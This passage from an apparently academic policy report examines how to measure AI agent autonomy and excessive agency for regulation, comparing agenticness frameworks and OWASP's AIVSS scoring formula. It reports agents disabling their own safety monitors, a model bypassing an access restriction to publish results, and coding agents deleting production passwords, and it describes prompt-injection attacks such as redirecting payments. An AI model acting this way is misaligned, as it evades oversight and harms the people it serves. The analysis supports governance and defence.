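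OpenAI said the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), the agents may have followed instructions too zealously, or they may tend to evade monitoring. The confused deputy model can be stretched to cover overzealous agents, since a deputy can misread an order that wasn't meant to trick it. If the agents tend to evade monitoring, the model's assumption that the program means well is also wrong.

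An earlier case is harder to classify. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built to work alone for long periods, that was trying to improve a result on a public benchmark. Its instructions were to share the result only inside the company, but the benchmark's instructions asked entrants to publish, so the model got past a restriction on outside access and published the result. Much as in prompt injection, the model followed a document instead of its user, but the document's author was only explaining how to enter.

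Researchers have started to measure how often agents do more than the user asked. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on harmless tasks in folders that contained something the agent should leave alone. In one task, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and the only copy of some production passwords. A careful agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest, but three of the four agents deleted the passwords.

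Over about 7,500 runs, the agent software made more difference than the model inside it. OpenHands, which tends to stop and ask before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for the other three products. A follow-up benchmark, *SNARE* (2026), found overstepping in about one in five harmless tasks and attributed 56% of the variation to the agent software. These rates probably overstate the problem in everyday work, because Qu and colleagues kept only tasks in which a reckless agent could overstep. Companies have also released newer models since. The software's influence is good news for regulators, because a deployer can choose and configure it.

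The wording of the task also mattered. Claude Code, one of the four agents, never overstepped when the prompt spelled out what the user had authorised, but overstepped in 17.1% of runs on the same tasks without that passage. Qu and colleagues treat the passage as a flaw in test design, because the agent can check its actions against the text instead of working out the limits itself. For a deployer, it looks more like an easy precaution. The result also suggests that vague job descriptions make agents more likely to overstep, as well as making "excessive" hard to judge.

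### How far limits on permissions help

OWASP can reasonably reply to the objection that the deputy model leaves these cases out, since neither its definition of excessive agency nor its measures depend on an attacker. An agent without permission to change its monitoring will find that monitoring much harder to weaken, whether it is obeying a stranger or being overzealous. OpenAI similarly says it is making monitoring harder for models to disable.

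An experiment in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) supports the reply. Mellafe Zuvic examined three toolkits for building agents and found that all of them control which tools a model can call, but none checks by default whether a particular call is allowed. In a simulated shop built with one of them, LangChain, a call that redirected the merchant's income to an attacker's account went through. When Mellafe Zuvic added a checkpoint that compares the account with a list the deployer has written and the model cannot alter, the checkpoint blocked the identical call.

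It also refused all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that was given the reason for each refusal and tried again, and it allowed all ten harmless calls in a separate test. These are small tests of the author's own product, but the logic is sound. The checkpoint checks only the call, so its decision doesn't depend on whether the call resulted from a hostile email, a tampered model or an overeager one.

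The reply is weaker when the harmful action uses a permission that the job requires. The tidy-up agent needs permission to delete files, and that permission covers the password backup. A checkpoint would protect the backup only if somebody had thought to list it. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* makes the same criticism of sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach but cannot prevent unintended actions that are permitted.

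More seriously, a capable agent may obtain access that nobody granted it. The formula for an unsupervised harmful action, *a* ∈ *F* ∩ *P* ∩ *U*, treats the permitted actions *P* as fixed by the deployer. OpenAI's long-running model was not supposed to have outside access, but it kept trying until it found a weakness in the restriction and got that access. Earlier models stopped trying at the same point. Two agents with identical tools and permissions can therefore carry different risks because one is better at finding gaps, but an inspector who reads only the permission records would rate them the same.

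OpenAI paused the model, then restored limited access with a monitor that follows the whole session, because a sequence of steps can be unacceptable even when each step looks acceptable. In July, OpenAI reported no serious circumvention since then. That is encouraging, but monitoring is also software, and the agents in the October cases weakened their own monitoring during ordinary coding jobs. Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to check whether users can change their own permissions applies even more strongly to an agent, since it may find a way to do so that its deployer doesn't know about. A regulator that relied on permission limits would have to test the barriers that enforce them against the model being deployed, and test again whenever the deployer switches to a more capable one.

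## Developer papers that grade how agentic a system is

Permission records do not show whether one model is better than another at getting past a barrier. To account for this difference, a regulator would need a measure of the agent itself. AI companies and academics have proposed several, but most describe what an agent can do or how freely it works, not whether its job requires that capability or freedom.

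### Agenticness as a matter of degree

In December 2023 Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper from OpenAI, defined agenticness as the extent to which a system can achieve complex goals in complex environments, adapting as it goes and with little direct supervision. They divide it into four components and illustrate each by comparing two systems:

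- Goal complexity is how hard the system's goals would be for a person, and how wide a range of goals it can achieve. A system that correctly answers questions about law and programming scores higher than one that only sorts the same questions into "law" and "programming".
- Environmental complexity is how complicated the settings are in which the system can succeed, for example because they involve several fields, many parties or many tools. A system that plays every board game expertly scores higher than one that plays only chess.
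- Adaptability is how well the system copes with the unexpected. Human customer-service staff score higher than an automated service that follows rules, because they can handle a request that nobody foresaw.
- Independent execution is how far the system can reliably achieve its goals with little supervision. A car that drives itself in certain circumstances scores higher than one that always needs a driver.

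The examples show which of two systems scores higher, but none of the components has a unit or a cut-off. The definition has no rule for combining them either, so it provides no way to tell whether a system that adapts better is more agentic than one that handles harder goals. This is deliberate, since Shavit and colleagues believe that "no clear line" separates agents from systems like GPT-4, and they expect progress on every component.

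"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" also says agenticness can bring benefits. A model that can search the web by itself and revise its searches may give more accurate answers. An assistant that asks its user good questions at the right moment may be more helpful than an app with dozens of settings. The paper illustrates the risks with a hypothetical assistant that buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan when its user wants supplies for baking a Japanese cheesecake.

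Agenticness can be a poor measure of danger because independent execution counts only goals that the system achieves reliably. An assistant that buys plane tickets by mistake scores lower than one that buys the right flour, even though the first does more damage.

### Impact and surroundings

Earlier in 2023, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, proposed four properties that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination. Underspecification means the system can reach a goal without being told how. Directness of impact means its actions affect the world without a person in between. Goal-directedness means it acts as if pursuing a particular measurable objective. Long-term planning means it makes decisions that build on one another, or predictions that reach far ahead.

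The paper's example is a literature review. With a search engine, the user has to type the queries, choose the papers and write the text, while with a more agentic system the user only has to provide the topic.

Directness of impact is probably the most useful of the four for a regulator, because an approval step lowers it immediately, however capable the model is. It is less clear whether an approval step also lowers independent execution, the OpenAI criterion that concerns how much supervision a system needs to succeed. Chan and colleagues think autonomy corresponds most closely to directness of impact, but they don't equate autonomy with agency. In their view, many factory robots are highly autonomous but have no agency, because they affect only the product they are making.

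Like OpenAI's team, Chan and colleagues avoid a yes-or-no definition. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic systems, later used their four properties to describe its scope. It covers systems that combine the properties "to some significant degree", which a court could not apply as a threshold.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades agents on autonomy, goal complexity, generality and efficacy, the power to affect their surroundings. The efficacy grade runs from 0 to 5 and depends on how much the agent can change and whether it works in a simulation, through human intermediaries or directly on physical objects. An agent that can only observe gets 0 in all three settings. An agent with limited powers over physical objects gets 3, the same as one with intermediate powers that works through people.

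This improves on counting tools because the grade rises with the consequences. But an agent that pays invoices through a bank's software does not clearly fit any of the three settings, because the money is real, no person is involved, and the agent touches no physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the grades heuristics that need refinement, and payments seem like a good case to address first.

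They also point out that the same underlying model can have a very different profile in different surroundings or with different tools. A regulator therefore could not grade the model once and apply the result to every product built on it.

### Levels of autonomy

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade autonomy by what is left for the user to do. They imagine a user who asks an agent to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States:

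1. The user is an operator, who plans the research while the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request.
2. The user is a collaborator, who edits the plan, shares the work with the agent and can take over at any time.
3. The user is a consultant. The agent plans and leads the work, and asks for the user's preferences and expertise.
4. The user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it gets stuck, needs a password or wants to take a consequential action.
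5. The user is an observer, who can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

The model, the tools and the computer are the same at all five levels. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form and carry out an intention. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but a lot of autonomy if it runs all day without supervision.

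Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, sort several other scales by whether they grade the agent's performance on tasks, the agent's role or the user's role. The same number can mean different things on different scales. At level 3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, the agent does most tasks alone but needs a person's input for critical decisions. At level A3 in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), the agent carries out consequential actions by itself within set limits. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five user roles unchanged, so there is some convergence, but a statute that said "level 3" would still have to name the scale.

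The A-scale has the clearest boundary of the three scales, between A2 and A3. An A2 agent needs approval or equivalent outside confirmation before each consequential action, and an A3 agent does not. An inspector could check this from the approval settings, but would need a definition of "consequential".

Feng and colleagues want an outside body to certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. To find an agent's level, they suggest running it on a set of tasks without help, then gradually adding help from a user until it reaches a chosen success rate. An agent that reaches that rate without help is at level 5.

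This test partly undermines their distinction between autonomy and capability. When a deployer lets a weak agent run unsupervised, its user is only an observer. But if the agent passes the tasks only with constant help, the test puts it at level 1 or 2. Checking the approval settings would give a more accurate level in this case. Feng and colleagues object that inspecting an agent's code misses how it interacts with people. The objection is fair, because an agent may ask for help more often than its settings require.

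### Action space and autonomy

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) distinguishes an agent's autonomy, which is how far it decides for itself how to pursue an objective, from its authority, which is what it has permission to do. The Forum (2025) had earlier compared a robot vacuum cleaner with a personal digital assistant. The vacuum cleaner has medium autonomy but little authority, and works in a simple environment. The assistant needs much more scrutiny because it may access sensitive data on several systems and act for its user.

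IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, makes nearly the same split but uses the term "action space" instead of "authority". An agent's tools, and its permissions on those tools, determine its action space. Its instructions and the level of human involvement determine its autonomy. IMDA illustrates the split with a software engineering agent. A grid for such an agent might look like this:

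| | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small action space | Edits a copy of the code, following a fixed procedure, and a person approves each edit | Looks for bugs in a copy of the code and fixes them overnight, unsupervised |
| Large action space | Can change the live product, but a person approves each release | Finds bugs, fixes them and releases the fixes to customers by itself |

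The unsupervised agent in the top row can waste a night's computing, but it cannot break the live product. The supervised agent in the bottom row can break it if a tired reviewer approves a bad release. A single scale of "autonomy" would still rank the unsupervised agent as more worrying.

The action space covers both functionality and permissions, so it avoids the dispute over how to classify a shell tool. IMDA describes a newer case, the computer use agent, whose main tool is a computer with a browser. Such an agent can do whatever a person could do by clicking and typing, so a reader learns almost nothing from a list of its tools, and the account's permissions matter most.

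IMDA's concept of autonomy is harder to apply because it combines how freely an agent plans its own steps with how little it is supervised, and these can vary separately. The calculator agent follows a fixed procedure, which suggests low autonomy, but nobody supervises it, which suggests high autonomy. An agent that makes its own plans but needs approval for each step is the reverse. OWASP's concept is narrower and covers only whether high-impact actions go ahead without a check, so it would separate the two agents without any need to weigh planning against supervision.

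### How much autonomy people actually give agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026. It uses records from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made by the software of Anthropic's customers.

Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median was about 45 seconds. By early January, the longest 0.1% of these stretches lasted at least 45 minutes, up from under 25 minutes about three months earlier. Minutes would be a poor unit for a law, because a faster agent could do far more within the same time limit. Anthropic offers a mode in which one of its models produces output 2.5 times as fast.

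By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. New users turned approval off entirely in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 previous sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks people move from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. In either case, an inspector who looked only at the approval setting would underestimate how much experienced users supervise.

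For the tool calls, Anthropic had Claude score risk and autonomy from 1 to 10, then averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. By these scores, autonomy alone is a poor guide to harm. Automated checks that a system is still running scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. A few groups scored high on both, though Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest were security tests.

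Claude assigned the scores without fixed criteria for each number, and Anthropic treats them as a way to compare actions, not as precise measurements. Anthropic also estimated that 73% of the calls had some human involvement, but the true share is probably lower because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

Anthropic concludes that autonomy is "not a fixed property of a model or system", because the model's behaviour, the product's design and the user's habits all affect it. It also says regulators should not yet require particular forms of supervision. Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from that restraint, but the data support its description of autonomy.

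### Ability and need

Security papers from the same industry are closer to OWASP, because they compare an agent's powers with its purpose. Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025), in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, argue that autonomy and power make an agent both more useful and more risky. They therefore propose fitting a general-purpose agent's permissions to each request, for example by disabling file deletion while the user wants help with creative writing. This makes it easier to judge which permissions the agent needs, since a single request has a clearer purpose than a whole product. But the system has to identify that purpose, and if it uses a model to do so, an attacker may be able to manipulate the model.

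OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), which cites OWASP's entry on excessive agency, describes an invoice-processing agent that detects that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that the work can continue. Even if the supplier and the amount are within the agent's limits, the renewal is outside its task because it commits the company to a contract.

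Let *N* be the set of actions that the job needs. With *F* for what the tools offer and *P* for what other systems permit, an agent's excess is

(*F* ∩ *P*) \ *N*

meaning everything the agent can do that the job doesn't need. The model appears nowhere in this expression. Agenticness does depend on the model, as well as on the tools and the surroundings, but *N* plays no part in it. The two measures can therefore move independently.

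Suppose two software teams use the same model with the same tools and the same login, which lets the agent propose and release code changes. One team wants the agent to do both, while the other wants it only to propose changes for people to review. The two agents are equally agentic, but only the second has more permission than it needs, because it can release code.

Suppose the second team replaces its model with a much stronger one. The agent becomes more agentic, because it copes better with surprises and finishes harder tasks, but its excess stays the same. It is hard to say whether the agent is now more dangerous. The weaker model was more likely to release a broken fix by mistake, while the stronger one could do more harm if it misunderstood its task or found a way around a restriction. Neither measure answers the question, because agenticness doesn't show which powers are unnecessary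 and excess doesn't cover how the model is likely to use them.

OpenAI's security guide has a third measure, an agent's "maximum completed effect", which is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. If *U* is the set of actions that go ahead without approval, this is roughly the worst result the agent can bring about using only actions in *F* ∩ *P* ∩ *U*. The measure avoids the dispute over need, so a deployer could not lower it by describing the product more broadly.

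### The measures as legal criteria

The table applies four of the five conditions for a legal criterion to the main measures.

| Measure | Observable? | Would assessors agree? | Threshold | Tracks harm? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's four components | Through tests | Only if they use the same tests | None | Weakly, since competence raises the score |
| Directness of impact | From approval settings | Mostly | None | Partly, since harmless actions can be direct |
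| Efficacy | From tools and surroundings | Not for online payments | Grades from 0 to 5 | Fairly well |
| User's role | From settings and logs | Less so for neighbouring levels | Five levels | Partly, since it ignores the action space |
| Action space | From tool lists and permission records | Yes | None | Partly, since it ignores supervision |
| Maximum completed effect | From records and approval settings | On what is possible, less on what is worst | None | Well |

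Scales with levels provide possible thresholds but no reason to choose one. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent at level 4 may be about as risky as one at level 5 if the level 4 agent needs only a simple approval.

Goal complexity is the component of agenticness closest to having a unit. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest comparing an agent's tasks with the time or number of steps that people need for them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, does something similar. Anthropic cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, succeeded half the time at tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. A law could set a limit in hours, but that would restrict a model's competence regardless of what the deployer had connected it to. The limit would exclude an agent able to do a week's work on a copy of some code but allow one that empties a bank account in a single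 step.

None of the measures meets the remaining condition, that a finding should still hold after tools or settings change. Feng and colleagues accept this limit for their certificates, which each cover one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. Adding a tool that can alter a database invalidates the certificate, and the developer has to apply again, though a minor change may get a quicker review. This works if changes are rare and the deployer knows about them. But OpenAI warns that an update may give a read-only connector write access, so an agent can gain new actions without its deployer changing anything.

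## Scoring systems that turn autonomy and tool access into numbers

Security engineers score software flaws to decide which to fix first, so their scores have cut-offs, which most measures of agenticness lack. OWASP has adapted the best-known of these scoring systems to agents, with autonomy and tool access among the inputs. A legislator could in principle use the adapted score, for example by restricting any agent that scores 7 or more out of 10.

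### CVSS, the standard severity score

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. FIRST, an association of security incident response teams, maintains it. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) explains that an assessor answers a fixed set of questions about the flaw, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network, whether the attack requires a user to take part, and how badly the attack damages confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each answer has a numerical value, and a formula turns the values into a base score. A score from 0.1 to 3.9 is Low, 4.0 to 6.9 is Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 is High, and 9.0 or above is Critical.

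FIRST intends the CVSS base score to be the same wherever the software runs, and offers optional scores that adjust it to a user's circumstances. A fixed base score suits a flaw in a web browser better than a weakness in an agent, because the effects of the agent's weakness depend on its tools and permissions. FIRST warns that CVSS measures severity, not risk, but 56% of the CVSS users whom Wunder and colleagues surveyed use it in risk assessments.

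### How AIVSS adds the agent's properties

OWASP's adaptation is the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). The project announced version 0.8 on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). *AI Risk Scoring Frameworks* (Westcott, 2026) reviewed that version in July, when it was still current.

The assessor starts with the flaw's score under CVSS 4.0, then uses OWASP's published rubrics to rate ten properties of the agent as 0 (absent), 0.5 (partial) or 1 (full). The autonomy rating is 0 if a person is always involved before an action takes effect, 0.5 if the agent acts alone only in non-critical or test settings, and 1 if it acts alone in production or critical systems. The tools rating is 0 for read-only tools or no outside access, 0.5 for a tightly restricted mix of reading and writing, and 1 for broad, powerful tools such as control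 of a company's cloud systems.

Let *B* be the CVSS base score, *S* the sum of the ten ratings, *T* a threat multiplier and *M* a mitigation factor. Then

uplift = (10 − *B*) × (*S* / 10) × *T*

score = (*B* + uplift) × *M*

*T* is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has shown that an attack works, and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. OWASP uses 0.97 by default, because attacks on agents are often written in ordinary language and it takes little work to turn a demonstration into a real attack. *M* is 1 for weak or no mitigations, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

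The table gives the ratings for one of OWASP's examples and for two versions of the email assistant introduced earlier. The ratings for the email assistant are illustrative.

| Factor | What raises the rating | OWASP's example | Assistant that only reads | Assistant that sends unaided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomy | Acting without a person's approval | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Tools | Broad or powerful tools | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
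| Language | Ordinary language drives the agent's actions | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Context | Decisions that draw on many signals from the surroundings | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | Different actions for the same input | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Opacity | Decisions that nobody can trace | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Persistence | Memory that lasts between sessions | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Identity | Taking on other roles or permissions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
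| Multi-agent | Working with other agents | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-modification | Changing its own instructions, tools or code | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | 6.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 |

In OWASP's example, an attacker uses prompt injection to gradually shift the goal of a long-running online assistant until the assistant gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is only 2.1, because the attack is difficult and the damage small. Adding the uplift of (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98 gives a final score of 7.1, or High. OWASP concludes that the danger comes mainly from how the agent is set up, and advises deployers to restrict its autonomy, tools and memory instead of concentrating on the flaw.

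That is sensible advice, but the score depends on a doubtful rating. OWASP gives the assistant a full 1 for self-modification because it "updates its own goal state" during the attack. Under the rubric, a 1 is for agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or write and run code. Agents that can update only their own prompts or settings get 0.5. With 0.5, the score falls to 6.7, which is Medium. OWASP's own example is so close to the boundary that two outside assessors could easily assign it different severity levels.

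### Scoring the email assistant

Suppose that the email assistant's weakness to prompt injection has a CVSS score of 6.0, that a working attack exists, and that the deployer has no other mitigations. For the assistant that only reads, leaving the user to send any messages, the calculation is

6.0 + (4.0 × 0.30 × 0.97) = 7.2

For the assistant that sends messages unaided, it is

6.0 + (4.0 × 0.45 × 0.97) = 7.7

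Both assistants score in the High band, although a stranger can make only one of them email the user's private messages to an outside address. OWASP tells assessors to treat differences within a band as equivalent, so under its guidance the two need equally urgent attention.

The comparison is a little unfair to AIVSS because it keeps the CVSS score at 6.0 for both assistants. A successful attack does less damage to confidentiality if the assistant cannot send anything, so the read-only assistant's CVSS score should be lower. A drop to 5.6 would be enough to rate it Medium. An assessor who scores CVSS separately for each assistant will therefore probably put the two in different bands. But most of the difference would then come from the CVSS questions about damage, and the new ratings for autonomy and tools would contribute about half a point.

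The ratings are debatable. A personal mailbox in daily use is a production system, which suggests an autonomy score of 1, but most people would not call it critical, which suggests 0.5. The rubric for tools gives 0 to anything read-only, including a tool that only opens web pages, although such a tool can still leak a password.

Like the measures of agenticness, AIVSS does not account for what the agent's job requires. The assistant that sends email on its own scores 7.7 whether its deployer wanted it to answer email or only summarise it.

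### Problems with the formula

When there are no mitigations, the AIVSS score is a weighted average of the CVSS score and 10. Writing *k* for (*S* / 10) × *T*,

score = (1 − *k*) × *B* + *k* × 10

The ten ratings therefore only determine how far the score rises towards 10. Oddly, this means that autonomy adds less to the score when the flaw is more severe. Raising the autonomy rating from 0 to 1 adds (10 − *B*) / 10 × *T*, which is 0.77 points for a flaw with a CVSS score of 2.1 but only 0.06 points for one with a score of 9.4.

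In another of OWASP's examples, an attacker takes over an internet-facing agent with powerful programming tools and uses it to infect a company's internal systems. The CVSS score is 9.4, the ratings add up to 9.0, and the final score is 9.9. If the deployer required a person to approve every action, the autonomy rating would fall from 1 to 0, but with the same base score the final score would still round to 9.9. This hardly matters to an engineer, who should fix such a severe flaw first either way. A law about autonomy would need a score that responds most to human approval where the possible damage is greatest, because that is where approval matters most.

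The ten ratings are also interchangeable, so an agent that acts alone but remembers nothing gets the same sum as an otherwise identical agent that needs approval for everything but has a long-term memory. OWASP has a separate table of the factors that matter most for each kind of risk, which for tool misuse are autonomy, tools and language. The formula doesn't use that table and gives all ten factors the same weight for every risk. Adding the ratings can also understate risks that are small separately but large together.

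The mitigation factor affects the score far more than any of the ten. Strong mitigations multiply the score by 0.67, and *B* plus the uplift cannot exceed 10, so an agent with strong mitigations cannot score above 6.7, which is Medium. OWASP describes an agent that shuts down a city's water supply after malware feeds it false data. It scores 9.2 without mitigations and 6.1 with strong ones. A law that restricted agents scoring High or above would exempt every agent whose assessor judged the mitigations strong, including this one. OWASP says that 0.67 is provisional and that it plans to adjust the value as organisations report how well their mitigations work.

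Two assessors may well disagree about how strong the mitigations are. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors independently graded the strength of 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They agreed exactly in 60% of cases and were within one grade in 96.7%. Most disagreements arose where documents described a control but nothing in the system proved that it was enforced. In AIVSS, a difference of one grade could change the severity rating. The agent with the programming tools is Critical at 9.9 with weak mitigations, High at 8.2 with partial ones and Medium at 6.6 with strong ones.

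A more basic statistical problem with the formula is that its ratings are ordinal, meaning that they rank agents without measuring the distance between them. An agent rated 0.5 for tools ranks between agents rated 0 and 1, but nobody has shown that it falls exactly halfway. OWASP accepts that final scores are ordinal and tells users not to average them, because the average of ordinal values "has no meaningful interpretation". But the formula itself averages ten ordinal ratings when it divides their sum by ten.

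The choice of 0.5 can affect which band a system falls in. If OWASP had set "partial" at 0.3, which would be no less defensible, the email assistant that only reads would score 6.9 and the one that sends unaided would score 7.4, which would put them in different bands. Wunder and colleagues cite a similar criticism of CVSS by Spring and colleagues, that its formula has no empirical or theoretical justification.

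### A decision table instead of a sum

OWASP is also developing a method that uses no arithmetic, which it intends people to use alongside the scores. CERT/CC's *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level* sets out a draft of one part. CERT/CC is a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws. The assessor makes three judgements about the agent:

- Execution power is how far it can act alone and affect other systems.
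- Environment and adaptation is how much its surroundings, its memory and other agents can change its behaviour.
- Predictability and influence is how well people can foresee and check what it does.

A table then assigns one of three levels. A Copilot is a heavily constrained assistant that needs human oversight and has no permission to run code. A Specialist has significant autonomy within a defined domain. A Prime Mover has broad autonomy and can direct other systems, modify its own logic and interact with critical infrastructure.

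| Execution power | Environment | Verifiable | Uncertain | Opaque |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constrained | Isolated | Copilot | Copilot | Specialist |
| Constrained | Connected | Copilot | Specialist | Specialist |
| Constrained | Pervasive | Specialist | Specialist | Prime Mover |
| Capable | Isolated | Copilot | Specialist | Specialist |
| Capable | Connected | Specialist | Specialist | Specialist |
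| Capable | Pervasive | Specialist | Specialist | Prime Mover |
| High leverage | Isolated | Specialist | Specialist | Prime Mover |
| High leverage | Connected | Specialist | Specialist | Prime Mover |
| High leverage | Pervasive | Prime Mover | Prime Mover | Prime Mover |

The table has an advantage over a sum because the effect of each judgement can depend on the others. For a connected agent, a change from uncertain to opaque behaviour raises the level to Prime Mover if the agent has high leverage, but makes no difference if it has constrained power. Anyone who disagrees with a result can also dispute the row that produced it, which is much harder to do with a formula.

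One row is very hard to defend as a description of autonomy. It classifies an agent with constrained execution power as a Prime Mover if its environment is pervasive and its behaviour is opaque. By definition, such an agent has little ability to act alone or affect other systems, but the label describes it as having broad autonomy and access to critical infrastructure. The row may be reasonable as a warning to engineers to take extra care with a system that nobody can predict, but in a statute it would put an agent that can do very little in the most restricted class.

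CERT/CC recommends using the table but also lets assessors choose the level directly from the three definitions. An assessor who used the definitions would probably call this agent a Copilot, because its actions are heavily constrained. The two methods could therefore give opposite answers about this agent.

The table assesses the email assistant no better than the AIVSS score does. If the assistant's environment is connected and its behaviour is uncertain, the table classes it as a Specialist whether its execution power is constrained, capable or high leverage. The table puts 16 of its 27 combinations in this middle level, so the level covers agents with very different powers.

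### How far assessors agree

The best evidence on whether separate assessors agree comes from CVSS, which has been in use for much longer than AIVSS. Wunder and colleagues asked 196 CVSS users, who averaged six and a half years' experience with it, to each rate four of eight flaws using version 3.1. The analysis focused on three questions that experienced users had found troublesome, so the results probably overstate disagreement across CVSS as a whole.

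The question closest to autonomy is whether anyone other than the attacker has to take part in the attack. In one case, the attacker plants malicious code on a web page, and the code runs when somebody visits. The official guidance counts the visit as taking part, but only 58% of the assessors did. Their agreement was 0.02, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is about what random answers would produce. Agreement was 0.25 when the victim had to click on a malicious link. Approval of an agent's actions raises the same kind of difficulty, since one assessor might count a user who clicks "yes" to everything as a human check and another might not.

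The assessors did almost as badly at judging whether a flaw affects systems beyond the one that contains it. They split roughly 60 to 40 on all five flaws in the analysis, and their agreement score never reached 0.1. One participant compared asking ten people to getting "10 coin tosses". CVSS 4.0 has since replaced this question with separate ratings for damage to the flawed system and to others, which may improve agreement.

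Participants were also inconsistent with their own earlier ratings. Nine months later, 59 of them rated two of the same flaws again. 68% changed at least one severity rating, and 51 of the 118 repeated ratings changed overall. In practice, colleagues often check each other's scores, which probably reduces the inconsistency. More years of using CVSS made no difference to accuracy, but people who consulted the official documents while scoring were more accurate. Regulators could find this somewhat encouraging, because it is easier to write clear guidance and require assessors to use it than to find more experienced assessors.

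The only test of rater agreement on AIVSS gave much better results. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) analyses threats to the Agent Payments Protocol, a standard that lets agents make purchases. One person scored the threats, then eight others from universities and industry rated them independently after practising on two examples. The eight answered the 11 CVSS questions and rated the ten agent factors, without calculating a score or choosing a band. The bands calculated from their answers matched the original rater's in 111 of 120 cases, and any two raters' bands agreed about 92% of the time.

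This is good evidence that trained people with a shared rubric can agree on an AIVSS band. It is weaker evidence that they agree on autonomy, because very different autonomy ratings can produce the same band. One assessor could give the email assistant 0 for both autonomy and tools, another could give it 1 and 0.5, and both would report High. Agreement is also easier when most results fall into a few bands. In OWASP's ten official examples, the CVSS scores range from Low to Critical, but every AIVSS score is High or Critical. The 92% figure is not corrected for chance agreement. A regulator that wants to use the autonomy rating by itself would need a separate test of how well assessors agree on it.

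The choice of scoring system would matter even if assessors agreed perfectly. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared CVSS with three other systems for ranking flaws and found little or no agreement between them, apparently because they measure different things. A law that required agents to have a "low security score" would have to name the scoring system and its version.

### Keeping the score up to date

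OWASP calls for a new assessment whenever a material change, such as a new tool or model, may alter the risk. Westcott doubts that most organisations could keep up. OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, had 555 releases between January and mid-July 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Code had 165. If 3% of the Codex releases changed the risk, its users would have needed to rescore a single flaw at least 15 times in about six months. The 3% is Westcott's assumption, and Westcott's employer, Spektion, sells a different approach that monitors software as it runs. But the release counts come from public records, and even a much lower percentage would be a burden for a company with dozens of agents.

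Westcott also says that AIVSS works only for flaws already listed in the public CVE catalogue. OWASP's examples suggest otherwise, because they score hypothetical scenarios that have no CVE entry. If an entry were required, AIVSS could rarely be used to score excessive agency, which would seldom appear in a catalogue of product flaws.

CERT/CC's approach takes less work because the assessor gives the whole system one level and reviews it periodically, for instance at major updates. But if an update gives the agent new powers a week after a review, the old level stays on file until the next review.

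## Why combinations of permissions are riskier than their parts

An email assistant that can both read its user's mail and send messages can forward private mail to a stranger, which neither permission allows by itself. Scoring systems that add up separate ratings, such as AIVSS, can miss this kind of risk.

Let *R*(*S*) be the harm to expect over a year from an agent that holds the set of permissions *S*. For two sets *A* and *B* with no permission in common, the claim is that sometimes

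*R*(*A* ∪ *B*) > *R*(*A*) + *R*(*B*)

The inequality doesn't always hold. If two permissions each let an agent delete the same folder, having both is hardly riskier than having one, so the joint risk is less than the sum. The number of permissions is therefore a poor measure of risk, and an inspector has to know which combinations are dangerous.

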